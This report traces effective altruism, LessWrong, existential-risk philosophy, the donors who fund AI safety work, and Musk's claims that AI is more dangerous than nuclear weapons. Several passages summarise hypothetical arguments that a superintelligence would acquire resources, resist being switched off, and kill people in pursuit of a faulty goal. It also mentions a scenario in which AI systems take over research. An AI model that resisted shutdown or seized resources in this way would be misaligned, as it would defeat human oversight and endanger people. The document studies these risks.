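# Effective altruism, the rationalist community, Silicon Valley and Elon Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons

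## What are effective altruism, the rationalist community and existential risk?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good, and acts on the answer. It came out of charity research and Oxford philosophy. The rationalist community came out of mailing lists and blogs, and grew around the blog LessWrong and its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI. It is concerned with better reasoning and the danger from advanced AI. By 2014 the two groups had many members in common and shared an unusual worry that people might build a machine able to destroy humanity. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, brought a version of that worry to a mass audience in August 2014, when he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

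### From charity research to effective altruism

EA's first organisations dealt with poverty, and AI played no part in their founding. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, eight friends who worked in finance tried in their spare time to decide where to donate, and found that charities rarely published evidence on whether their programmes worked. Private foundations refused to share what they knew. In 2007 two of the group, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and made GiveWell a full-time charity evaluator. By 2013 it recommended three charities, which worked on malaria, parasitic worms and cash transfers to the poor.

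Effective altruism's moral philosophy came from Peter Singer, who argues that people in rich countries should give far more than they do to people in extreme poverty. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher moved by Singer's ideas, decided in 2009 to give away a large part of his income. That November he and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge a share of their income, normally 10%, to cost-effective charities. It had 64 members after a year and passed 1,000 in 2015, according to the University of Oxford's *1000 people match Oxford philosopher's '10% of future income' charity pledge* (2015).

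MacAskill and Benjamin Todd then applied the same reasoning to careers. In February 2011 they gave a lecture on which careers do the most good, and several people in the audience changed their plans. The organisation that followed, 80,000 Hours, is named after the number of hours in a working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

The movement got its name when the two Oxford groups needed a shared legal body so that they could pay staff. MacAskill (2014) recalls in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* that the usual word for such people had been the joking "super-hardcore do-gooder". In December 2011 about 17 people voted clearly for "Centre for Effective Altruism" from a shortlist that also included "Centre for Rational Altruism" and "High Impact Alliance". MacAskill had expected the name to stay out of public view, but Singer used it in a TED talk that went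 online in May 2013, and it stuck. Readers of MacAskill's account soon pointed out older uses. Yudkowsky had written "effective altruist" in 2007, though he declined credit for coining the term, and the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI on which he was active, had included a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" since January 2003.

### Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute and LessWrong

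SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", opened in February 2000. On 27 July that year, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records. Its first purpose was to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. Yudkowsky then came to think such a system could be a mortal danger, and the institute turned to making it safe, when few AI scientists paid the problem any attention. This was an early form of what people now call AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005, where it found donors among technology founders, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

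According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had made less progress on AI safety than he wanted, and decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought such research required until there were enough people to carry it on. He began writing on the group blog Overcoming Bias with the economist Robin Hanson in November 2006, and moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong, in early 2009. Those posts, known as the Sequences, deal with overconfidence, wishful thinking and how to change one's mind in proportion to the evidence. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes them as the seed of the community.

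Many readers therefore arrived with no prior interest in AI. LessWrong's *2014 Survey Results* reported that 385 of 1,503 respondents had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction by Yudkowsky. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a sister organisation in the Bay Area, taught the same skills in workshops.

### Existential risk and the weight of the future

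The term "existential risk" comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He classed a deep worldwide recession and a conventional world war as global but endurable. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent global tyranny or a collapse without recovery.

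"Global catastrophic risk" covers any risk of harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity would recover. The term therefore includes every existential risk, along with many risks that are not existential. Bostrom held that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be existential, but that an all-out war between the United States and Russia might be, since nobody could be sure that humanity would recover from the climatic effects and the collapse that followed.

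In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills 100%. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because killing everyone would also prevent all future generations.

Counting future people can change which of two dangers is worse. Suppose that one has a 10% chance of killing a billion people, after which humanity recovers, and that the other has a 0.1% chance of killing everybody. If only people now alive count, the first is far worse, with an expected toll of 100 million deaths against about 8 million for the second. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which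 leaves room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. If those lives count too, a 0.1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives, which is 100,000 times the expected toll of the first danger.

Bostrom's result depends on assuming that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, and that value adds up across lives, including those of people who do not yet exist. Many philosophers reject one or the other. The calculation also assumes that if humanity survives this danger, it will go on to enjoy the billion years. A reply on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre disputes this. If the risk of extinction is 20% in this century and every later one, humanity will probably not last long whatever anyone does now. In the reply's model, removing this century's risk is then worth at most five times the value of a single century, which is a lot but far less than ten trillion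 lives. The astronomical figure requires the danger to be high now and later to fall and stay low.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The idea is older than the word, and reached EA in large part through Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". A person can be a longtermist without thinking about AI, or fear AI because it may harm people alive today.

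### Why AI might be such a risk

A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Musk was recommending Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* when he compared AI with nuclear weapons. The book's core argument was already in the 2002 paper. People who build an AI system have to give it a goal, and it is hard to write down a goal that leaves out nothing they care about. If the goal is slightly wrong, the makers can correct the mistakes of a weak system, but a system much more capable than they are could reach the goal by means they never considered. It would also have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve almost any goal. In Bostrom's example, the makers ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and without any malice it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing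 the person who asked. The argument assumes that such a system can be built and that its makers will fail to notice or fix the faulty goal in time. In 2002, no experiment supported either assumption.

At the time, Bostrom ranked nuclear war above AI. In his list of ways humanity might suddenly end, which he put roughly in order of probability and offered only as a basis for discussion, nuclear war was second and "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth. But he called nuclear war a mere prelude to the risks that the 21st century would bring.

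### Where the two communities met and where they differed

In the summer of 2013 Leverage Research, a group that wanted to enlarge the movement, hosted an Effective Altruism Summit. GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours took part, along with MIRI and CFAR. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, described the gathering in *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013). He divided EA into work on poverty, animal suffering, the far future and the movement itself. MIRI belonged to the far-future group, as did the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre at Oxford. Muehlhauser also wrote that LessWrong was where "much of today's EA analysis and discussion occurs". He had an interest in saying so, since MIRI ran the site, but *Influencing the Far Future* (2013), from the Oxford group 80,000 Hours, also described the rationalists around CFAR as "relatively closely tied to effective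 altruism".

Effective altruism and the rationalist community overlapped in 2014. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, covered 813 self-described effective altruists. The largest group, 255 people (31%), had first heard of EA through LessWrong, followed by 119 who had heard of it from friends. More respondents lived in the San Francisco Bay Area than anywhere else, including London and Oxford. MIRI was the fourth most common recipient of their donations, with 77 donors compared with 211 for the Against Malaria Foundation.

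The share of survey respondents who found EA through LessWrong is probably too high, because the organisers posted the survey there but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. Still, LessWrong came second when 80,000 Hours asked its own members how they had found EA, which is further evidence that it was an important source of recruits.

The overlap is smaller among rationalists. In the LessWrong census, 28% of respondents identified as effective altruists, and 13% said they took part in the EA community.

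The surveys also show different priorities. Of the 813 effective altruists, 579 supported work on poverty and 332 supported work on risks from AI (they could choose several causes). A third of the effective altruists were vegetarian or vegan, compared with a tenth of LessWrong's respondents. The rationalists also disagreed among themselves about AI. When the census asked them to pick a type of global catastrophic risk, engineered pandemics were the most common choice at 21%, while "unfriendly AI" and nuclear war each got 16%. They rated MIRI's mission at 3.9 and its effectiveness at 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

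People dispute how much of EA's interest in extinction came from the rationalists. An EA Forum contributor called existential risk as an EA cause "solely a product of Eliezer Yudkowsky" in *Effective altruism as global catastrophe mitigation* (2018). That overstates his influence, because Bostrom had published the concept before LessWrong existed and worked at the same university as Ord and MacAskill. The claim is more plausible for the many members who came to EA through LessWrong.

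The sharpest disagreement was over what followed from the arithmetic. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom had written that utilitarians could simplify their duty to "Minimize existential risk!" A post on GiveWell's blog called that inference flawed, and reported that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had denied in conversation that the essay was meant to make it. Karnofsky held that even if nearly all value lies in the far future, ordinary work such as reducing poverty might do more to secure it than direct attempts to prevent extinction. Peter Hurford, who led the analysis of the EA survey, also published doubts about existential risk work in three LessWrong posts in July and August 2013.

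## Who in Silicon Valley paid for this work on AI?

In 2013, while effective altruists were debating whether to fund work on preventing extinction, a few people who had grown rich in technology were already funding it. Peter Thiel was the first, followed by Jaan Tallinn and then Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who soon gave far more than anyone else. Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried later donated from their cryptocurrency fortunes. "Silicon Valley" describes these donors only loosely, since Tallinn is Estonian and Buterin is Russian-Canadian, but much of the money went there.

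Spending on AI safety was small for a long time. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate by the Centre for Effective Altruism that the total in 2017 was about $9 million, less than the $10 million Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for research two years before. In 2025 the main funders gave roughly $570 million, nearly three quarters of it through one grantmaker.

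### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute

Thiel co-founded PayPal in 1998, made tens of millions of dollars when eBay bought it in 2002, and became Facebook's first outside investor. He liked causes that other rich people found odd. In 2010 he urged Silicon Valley's wealthy to pay for "breakthrough" work and argued that anything nobody has done before will look weird, according to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, was such a cause. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $1,627,000 from the Thiel Foundation.

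Thiel also helped pay for the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI that the institute ran from 2006, at first with Stanford University. At the end of 2013 he offered to match every donation to MIRI until 15 January 2014. When people who had never given much before gave $5,000 or more, he gave three dollars for each dollar they gave, so a $5,000 gift from one of them brought MIRI $20,000 in total. The offer encouraged others to give, but outsiders can't tell how much of his share Thiel would have given anyway.

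Thiel's other gifts are hard to date. Timelines Wiki gives his donation as an example of the large gifts not yet dated in its MIRI timeline. MIRI now lists the foundation as a past supporter, which means the foundation gave less than $500 in the five years to April 2026.

### How Jaan Tallinn became a donor

Tallinn was a founding engineer of the file-sharing program Kazaa and then of Skype. Around 2009, as his work at Skype was ending, he came across Yudkowsky's essays, wrote to him and met him in California. He had money and no fixed cause when he encountered the argument about AI. At EA Global (2018), a conference for effective altruists, the interviewer Nathan Labenz recalled first meeting Tallinn eight years earlier, just after Tallinn gave a talk at a Singularity Summit, a conference that Thiel had helped to start. In the talk, Tallinn said he was trying to work out what to do after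 Skype.

Tallinn then took the argument to other people. In 2011 he talked with GiveWell, which would later help Moskovitz and Tuna spend their fortune. The same year he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher about to move to Cambridge, and said he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price brought in the astronomer Martin Rees, and the three founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. In March 2014 Tallinn co-founded FLI with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three others. He had also been an investor in and director of the AI company DeepMind, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*.

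In the discussion under *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) explained why he, a European, spends so much in America. Apart from a few people at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, almost everyone who knew anything about AI safety when he became interested in it lived in the Bay Area, so he found his collaborators there. He called this partly "path-dependency". I think this is good evidence of how the network grew, because a donor is admitting that the people he happened to meet first shaped where the money went.

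### What Tallinn paid for

MIRI lists $1,631,447 from Tallinn personally, almost exactly what Thiel gave. It lists another $3,372,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019 with Tallinn as its main funder.

Some of his early gifts were in cryptocurrency. Fortune (2020) found in British company filings that he had given Faculty AI, a London machine-learning company, 350 Ether worth about $434,000 in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins worth about $316,000 in March 2020. His investment company owned just under 9% of Faculty.

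In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn (2020) committed to giving a minimum amount each year from 2020 to 2024, tied to the price of Ether. For 2024, the minimum was 20,000 times the year's lowest price for one Ether. That price was $2,100, so he owed $42 million. He funded $51 million of grants, plus $2 million for administration and software. A formula like this protects recipients if the donor has second thoughts, but the minimum falls whenever the price of Ether does.

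Most of the money now moves through the fund's "S-Process", short for "Simulation Process", which works as follows:

1. Tallinn invites outside evaluators, called recommenders, to study the applications.
2. For each applicant, each recommender draws a curve for how much good another dollar would do. The curve usually falls, because the first $100,000 may keep a group alive while the tenth only lets it grow.
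3. Tallinn draws similar curves for how much he wants to defer to each recommender.
4. Software uses all the curves to simulate many ways of dividing the money. The recommenders argue, revise their numbers, and run it again.
5. Tallinn makes the last adjustments and pays.

Recommenders do a lot of work for a part-time job. One in an earlier round, which gave away $9.6 million, described four meetings of several hours each, plus long stretches of reading and private discussion, and still thought this was too little work for that much money.

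In 2025 the process produced recommendations worth $34.33 million, well above the planned $10–20 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) found that 86% of the money went to AI. Tallinn offered $9.7 million of the total only as matching pledges, which recipients collect if they find other donors. He called this an experiment to make applicants raise money more widely, because requests to the fund were "getting ridiculously contested".

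The recommenders belong to the same small community as the applicants. Labenz was one of the twelve recommenders in 2025. Two others were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI, which was recommended for $1,607,000. Bourgon and Soares sat on the main panel, which recommended $46,000 of that. A separate panel of three, including the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recommended the other $1,561,000. There is no sign in the record that Bourgon and Soares steered money to their own institute. Still, friends and colleagues were judging one another's work, which is hard to avoid when the people who understand a field are also the people asking for grants.

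### One gift, from donor to result

The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of two endings, kill nearly everyone. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. Scott Alexander, a well-known rationalist blogger, helped write it. In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told an interviewer he had read it.

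When Tallinn posted his accounts for 2024 that April, someone replied that the project and *AI 2027* "got off the ground in significant part thanks to you". Grant recipients have reason to flatter their donors, and the reply doesn't show what would have happened without the money. Kokotajlo was already well known for leaving OpenAI and might have found another backer. Still, the path from donor to government was unusually short, since a founder's fortune paid a handful of writers whose scenario reached the White House within weeks. Later in 2025 the fund recommended a further $2,035,000 for the project, including $500,000 as a matching pledge.

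### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 and worked with GiveWell to decide what to support. The partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025. Unlike Tallinn, they came to AI slowly and through intermediaries. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes how this happened.

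GiveWell's staff spoke with the Singularity Institute in February 2011 and with Tallinn the same year, partly because GiveWell's readers kept asking about the institute. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, published a critique of it. In 2013 he discussed strategy with the institute, by then called MIRI, and brought two scientific advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic). He met MIRI's staff again in 2014.

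By then Karnofsky's team accepted that the stakes might be very high and that few philanthropists were paying attention. Scale and neglect are two of the three criteria effective altruist funders use to judge a problem, and the third is how solvable it is. The team was puzzled that mainstream computer scientists had so little to say about the argument, so in 2014 it interviewed several senior ones, including Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. It paused the inquiry when it learned that FLI would hold a conference on the subject, and attended that instead. At the time MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford each spent about $1 million a year.

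I would give Tallinn only modest credit for the decision to spend. He was one of several people who made the case to GiveWell in 2011, and the decision followed four years of reading and interviews. But he also co-founded the institute that held the conference. MIRI has since received $15,925,143 from Open Philanthropy, nearly ten times what MIRI credits to Thiel.

### From Facebook shares to a small grant

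The Moskovitz money starts as shares in a technology company, which the couple use to fund Good Ventures. Good Ventures leaves most of the choice of grants to Coefficient's staff, who look for projects and recommend which to fund. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated survey from a grant-making website, counts 119 people who work on grants at Coefficient, 43 of them on teams that deal with AI. Some of the staff came straight from the movement, including Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time of the 2013 summit. He joined Open Philanthropy in 2015 and became one of its main grantmakers on AI policy.

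The staff then pay nonprofits, many of which find and train people. Open Philanthropy's grants included about $250,000 for shared offices for AI safety workers in Toronto, $42,807 for a cybersecurity bootcamp for students, $20,000 for hackathon prizes, and $244,728 for a University of Chicago summer fellowship on existential risk. It also gave $1,032,947 of one founder's fortune to Founders Pledge, a charity that asks other entrepreneurs to promise part of what they will make when they sell their companies.

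The longest chain of funding runs through BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety. In 2025 Coefficient gave it $25.6 million over three years, and in September 2026 transferred its own programme for people changing careers to BlueDot. BlueDot in turn gives small grants, some within a week. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,276 of these grants, worth $9.15 million in total, or about $7,200 each. BlueDot has other donors, so not all of this is Moskovitz's and Tuna's money.

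This arrangement lets two people support thousands of strangers they could never assess themselves. But it also gives a few dozen grant staff great influence over which ideas about AI safety people are paid to work on, and applicants they reject have few other funders of similar size to turn to.

### Vitalik Buterin

Buterin invented Ethereum, the network whose currency is Ether. In 2021 he gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, the largest single gift in this account. Most of it was Shiba Inu, a joke coin whose makers had sent him a large share of the supply without asking. FLI used some of the money for a $25 million grant programme, announced that July.

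FLI's later grants have been modest. Its 2025 grants totalled $7.08 million, about 1% of Buterin's 2021 gift, and went to eight recipients. One was HITRECORD, a media company of the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, which received $1 million. FLI has paused its fellowship for doctoral students. It also spends money on its own campaigns for AI regulation, so its grants are only part of what Buterin's gift pays for.

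Buterin has also given MIRI $5,411,216. MIRI depends heavily on cryptocurrency. Its *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve donors of $500,000 or more, and three of them are anonymous Ethereum investors. The list seems to run from largest to smallest, since it does so wherever it can be checked against published totals. If the rest of the list follows the same order, one anonymous investor, who gave in 2018 and 2021, has given MIRI more than Open Philanthropy has. Public accounts of who pays for this work therefore don't identify at least one very large donor.

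### Sam Bankman-Fried and the FTX collapse

Bankman-Fried is the donor whose career effective altruism shaped most. In 2012, William MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT, and suggested that he might do more good by earning a fortune and giving it away than by working for a charity. He went into trading, founded the firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and became a billionaire. Alameda's recorded gifts to MIRI totaled only $132,226.

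Sam Bankman-Fried began giving on a large scale in February 2022, when he launched the FTX Future Fund. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran it, and MacAskill advised. The fund aimed to give away at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, spread across AI, pandemics and other threats to the long-run future. By comparison, Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to its technical AI safety, security and training work in all of 2024.

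Early in November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which could not pay them because Alameda had been using the money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that many of the grants they had promised would not be paid. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

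The collapse removed the only AI safety funder that had looked able to rival Open Philanthropy. People in the movement remember a surge of money that lasted a few months and perhaps doubled what AI safety had before. During those months, many of them left well-paid jobs to start new organisations. Funding then fell back to about its earlier level, but more people were now applying for it, so each application faced a higher bar.

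The collapse of FTX also affected charities that had already received their grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism's parent bodies agreed to return $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The movement's nuclear work suffered as well. The Future Fund had no endowment of its own, so its grants ended when the exchange collapsed.

### How much money there is now, and whose it is

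By Manifund's figures, AI safety philanthropy will more than triple between 2025 and 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
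| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million |

The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion. Both totals are rough. Some money appears twice, as when Coefficient pays BlueDot and BlueDot pays a student. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November, so its $250 million is a guess about the future. The totals also leave out companies' in-kind gifts, such as the computing time that Nvidia promised British researchers in October 2026 and valued at $250 million over five years.

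Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million in commitments to technical AI safety, security and training in 2025. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Manifund reaches $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public funds, which cover a somewhat different set of grants. The public grants database understates the total because it omits some grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution.

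By Manifund's figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026, or 62% without the guessed amount for the OpenAI Foundation. These shares overstate the couple's part in one respect, because they include money from other donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that more than $200 million of the over $1 billion it gave across all causes that year came from donors other than Good Ventures.

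They understate it in another, because Moskovitz also gives through funds that look independent. He joined Tallinn in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026 and provided $29.03 million of its $63.13 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a new fund from the people who run LessWrong. Its fifteen evaluators include Yudkowsky, Soares, Mowshowitz and Alexander. A nonprofit with several funders may therefore have fewer independent supporters than it seems. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among that research group's principal supporters, and Moskovitz now funds two of the three.

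There are new sources of money. Astralis pools gifts from more than a dozen donors in several countries and refuses money from the big AI companies. In September 2026, Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, promised €50 million over three to seven years. Fortunes made at Anthropic could add far more, though people who remember FTX warn against spending such money before it arrives. But the July *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an earlier version of Manifund's survey, reported that all the large funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been involved for a long time. Public alarm about AI had so far produced few big new donors.

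Small donors gave very little of the money. Longview Philanthropy, which otherwise advises the very rich, runs a public fund that received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Coefficient gave more than 270 times that total. Longview is now closing the fund.

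## What has Musk said about AI and nuclear weapons, and where did he get the idea?

Elon Musk has given AI safety far less money than Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but his views on it are much better known. His best-known statement is a tweet from early August 2014, which he began by recommending Nick Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*. He went on: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second tweet he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" and called this "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Pasick, in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, dates both tweets to 3 August, while 1news.az's *Илон Маск* dates the first to 2 August, probably because of time zones.

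When Musk calls AI "more dangerous" than nuclear weapons, he might mean that it is more likely to cause a catastrophe, or that the catastrophe would be deadlier. He might mean that AI is harder to control, since a warhead has no aims and cannot resist its owners. Or he might mean that governments regulate it less. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a giant asteroid impact would be deadlier than a nuclear war but is much less likely, and governments regulate almost every harmless product less than they regulate warheads.

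The word "potentially" makes Musk's 2014 tweet a claim about what AI could do, and he did not compare the odds of an AI disaster with those of a nuclear one. "More dangerous" could mean deadlier or harder to control here, and Bostrom's argument supports both meanings.

### Where the idea came from

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence need not care about anything people care about. He writes that its makers could try to build one that values human welfare, but that one that values only calculating the decimals of pi is just as possible and "probably technically easier". Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, gave the example, which he admitted was silly, of a superintelligent anti-virus program told to filter out as many infected emails as it can. The program works out that nobody will send any if everyone is dead and every computer is off. A nuclear war stops when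 the missiles run out and may leave survivors, but a machine whose goal conflicts with human survival has a reason to keep killing until nobody is left to interfere.

The Independent's *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is 'more dangerous than nukes'* pointed out that Bostrom also thought a superintelligence with good ethics could bring enormous rewards. Musk's tweet did not mention those rewards. Musk also seems to have come up with the ranking of AI above nuclear weapons himself. Bostrom's 2002 list put nuclear war higher, but it ranked risks by probability, and Musk may have meant a different kind of danger.

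According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, Musk also recommended James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. Like Bostrom, Barrat argues that almost any goal would lead an AI to protect itself and gather resources, so his book adds little independent support. A small circle of people was making this argument in 2014. To explain Musk's tweet, Pasick quoted Bostrom, two of his colleagues, Yudkowsky and Barrat, and no critics.

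Musk was already worried about AI before Bostrom's book came out in the summer of 2014. That June he told CNBC, with references to *The Terminator*, that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on what they were doing. One of them was Vicarious, a Californian start-up. CSER, the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, gave the same explanation for his investment in Vicarious. An investor may learn something about a company's work, but buying shares is an odd way to guard against a technology because the money also helps the company go faster.

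Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was reportedly an earlier influence. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Musk told Hassabis when they met in 2012 that a colony on Mars would let humanity outlive a world war or some other disaster on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of disasters. Musk thought it over and then invested in DeepMind. The story was published more than ten years later, after Musk had fallen out with the people who ran OpenAI and had reason to present himself as someone who had worried about AI early. *اے آئی کا بڑھتا خطرہ، ایلون مسک نے 12 سال پہلے ہی* (2026), from the Pakistani outlet Express News, reported that in September 2026 he again dated his concern to before 2014. The CNBC interview is better evidence because he gave it at the time.

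Roger McNamee, a technology investor, disagreed with Musk at once. He told CNBC that "worrying about AI is irrelevant" because the American government was watching everything its citizens did, buying fighter planes that couldn't fly and starting wars it couldn't win. He added that there was a good chance people would pollute the Earth beyond repair before AI worked. His objection was about timing, and it looks weaker now. He did not address how bad the outcome would be if AI did work.

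### MIT, October 2014

On 24 October 2014, at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aerospace department, an audience member asked Musk if he planned to enter the field of AI and if the technology was close to ready. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* has a transcript of his answer. Musk said that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably AI. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," he said, adding that in the stories a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it "doesn't work out". The questioner joked that there would be no HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, on the way to Mars. Musk replied that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison.

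Kedmey (2014) remarked on the "unusual force" of Musk's warning. Musk did not mention nuclear weapons, but calling AI the "biggest existential threat" implies that it is a greater existential threat than they are. A nuclear war could be many times likelier than an AI disaster and still be the smaller existential threat, if enough people survived it to rebuild. The demon story is about a man who is wrongly confident that he can control the demon.

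In October 2014 Musk also said he was "increasingly inclined" to want some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, so that nobody did "something very foolish". Over the next four years he made this tentative idea his main demand.

### North Korea, August 2017

By July 2017 Musk was calling AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called such claims "irresponsible". Keiran Harris, an Australian writer on effective altruism, took Musk's side in Quillette's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Importance of Taking AI Risks Seriously*. Harris wrote that the fear was that AI could harm people out of indifference, as people swat mosquitoes without hating them, and that it had nothing to do with killer robots.

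Harris defended Musk but still took the nuclear danger seriously. He found the public's attitude to the roughly 14,000 American and Russian warheads still in existence "alarmingly non-alarmist". He also thought AI could set off a nuclear war, because Russia might strike Silicon Valley first if it suspected that Google was about to build an AI that would give the company global dominance. If Harris is right, part of the danger of AI is that it makes nuclear war more likely, and it is hard to say which of the two is worse.

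A few weeks after the argument with Zuckerberg, Kim Jong Un threatened a missile strike on Guam, an American island in the Pacific. On Friday 11 August Musk tweeted that anyone who wasn't concerned about AI safety should be, because it was "vastly more risk than North Korea". He attached a picture that read "In the end the machines will win." Segarra (2017), in *Elon Musk*, also quotes a follow-up in which he wrote that nobody likes regulation, but that governments regulate cars, planes, food and drugs because they can endanger the public, and "AI should be too". Between the two statements, according to The Hill's *Elon Musk*, he boasted that OpenAI, which he had co-founded, had beaten the world's best players at a competitive video game.

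Headlines interpreted "risk" in Musk's tweet differently. *People are far more likely to be killed by artificial intelligence* (Sulleyman, 2017) treats it as likelihood, while the Inquirer's *Artificial Inteligence is deadlier than North Korea, Elon Musk warns* (2017) treats it as the death toll. In ordinary use the word covers both, so the tweet supports either reading. It is also a smaller claim than the one from 2014, because it compares AI with one small country that had a few warheads. A person could agree with Musk about North Korea and still think the American and Russian arsenals more dangerous than AI.

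### South by Southwest, March 2018

Musk made the comparison most forcefully on Sunday 11 March 2018 at South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology and arts festival in Austin, Texas, where Jonathan Nolan, a creator of the television series *Westworld*, was interviewing him. Musk said that the danger of AI was "much greater than the danger of nuclear warheads, by a lot", and that letting anyone build warheads if they wanted to "would be insane". SecurityBrief Asia's *Musk says AI 'more dangerous than nukes'* quotes him as then saying, "Mark my words: AI is far more dangerous than nukes, by far", without the "potentially" he had used in 2014. He also asked why there was no regulatory oversight.

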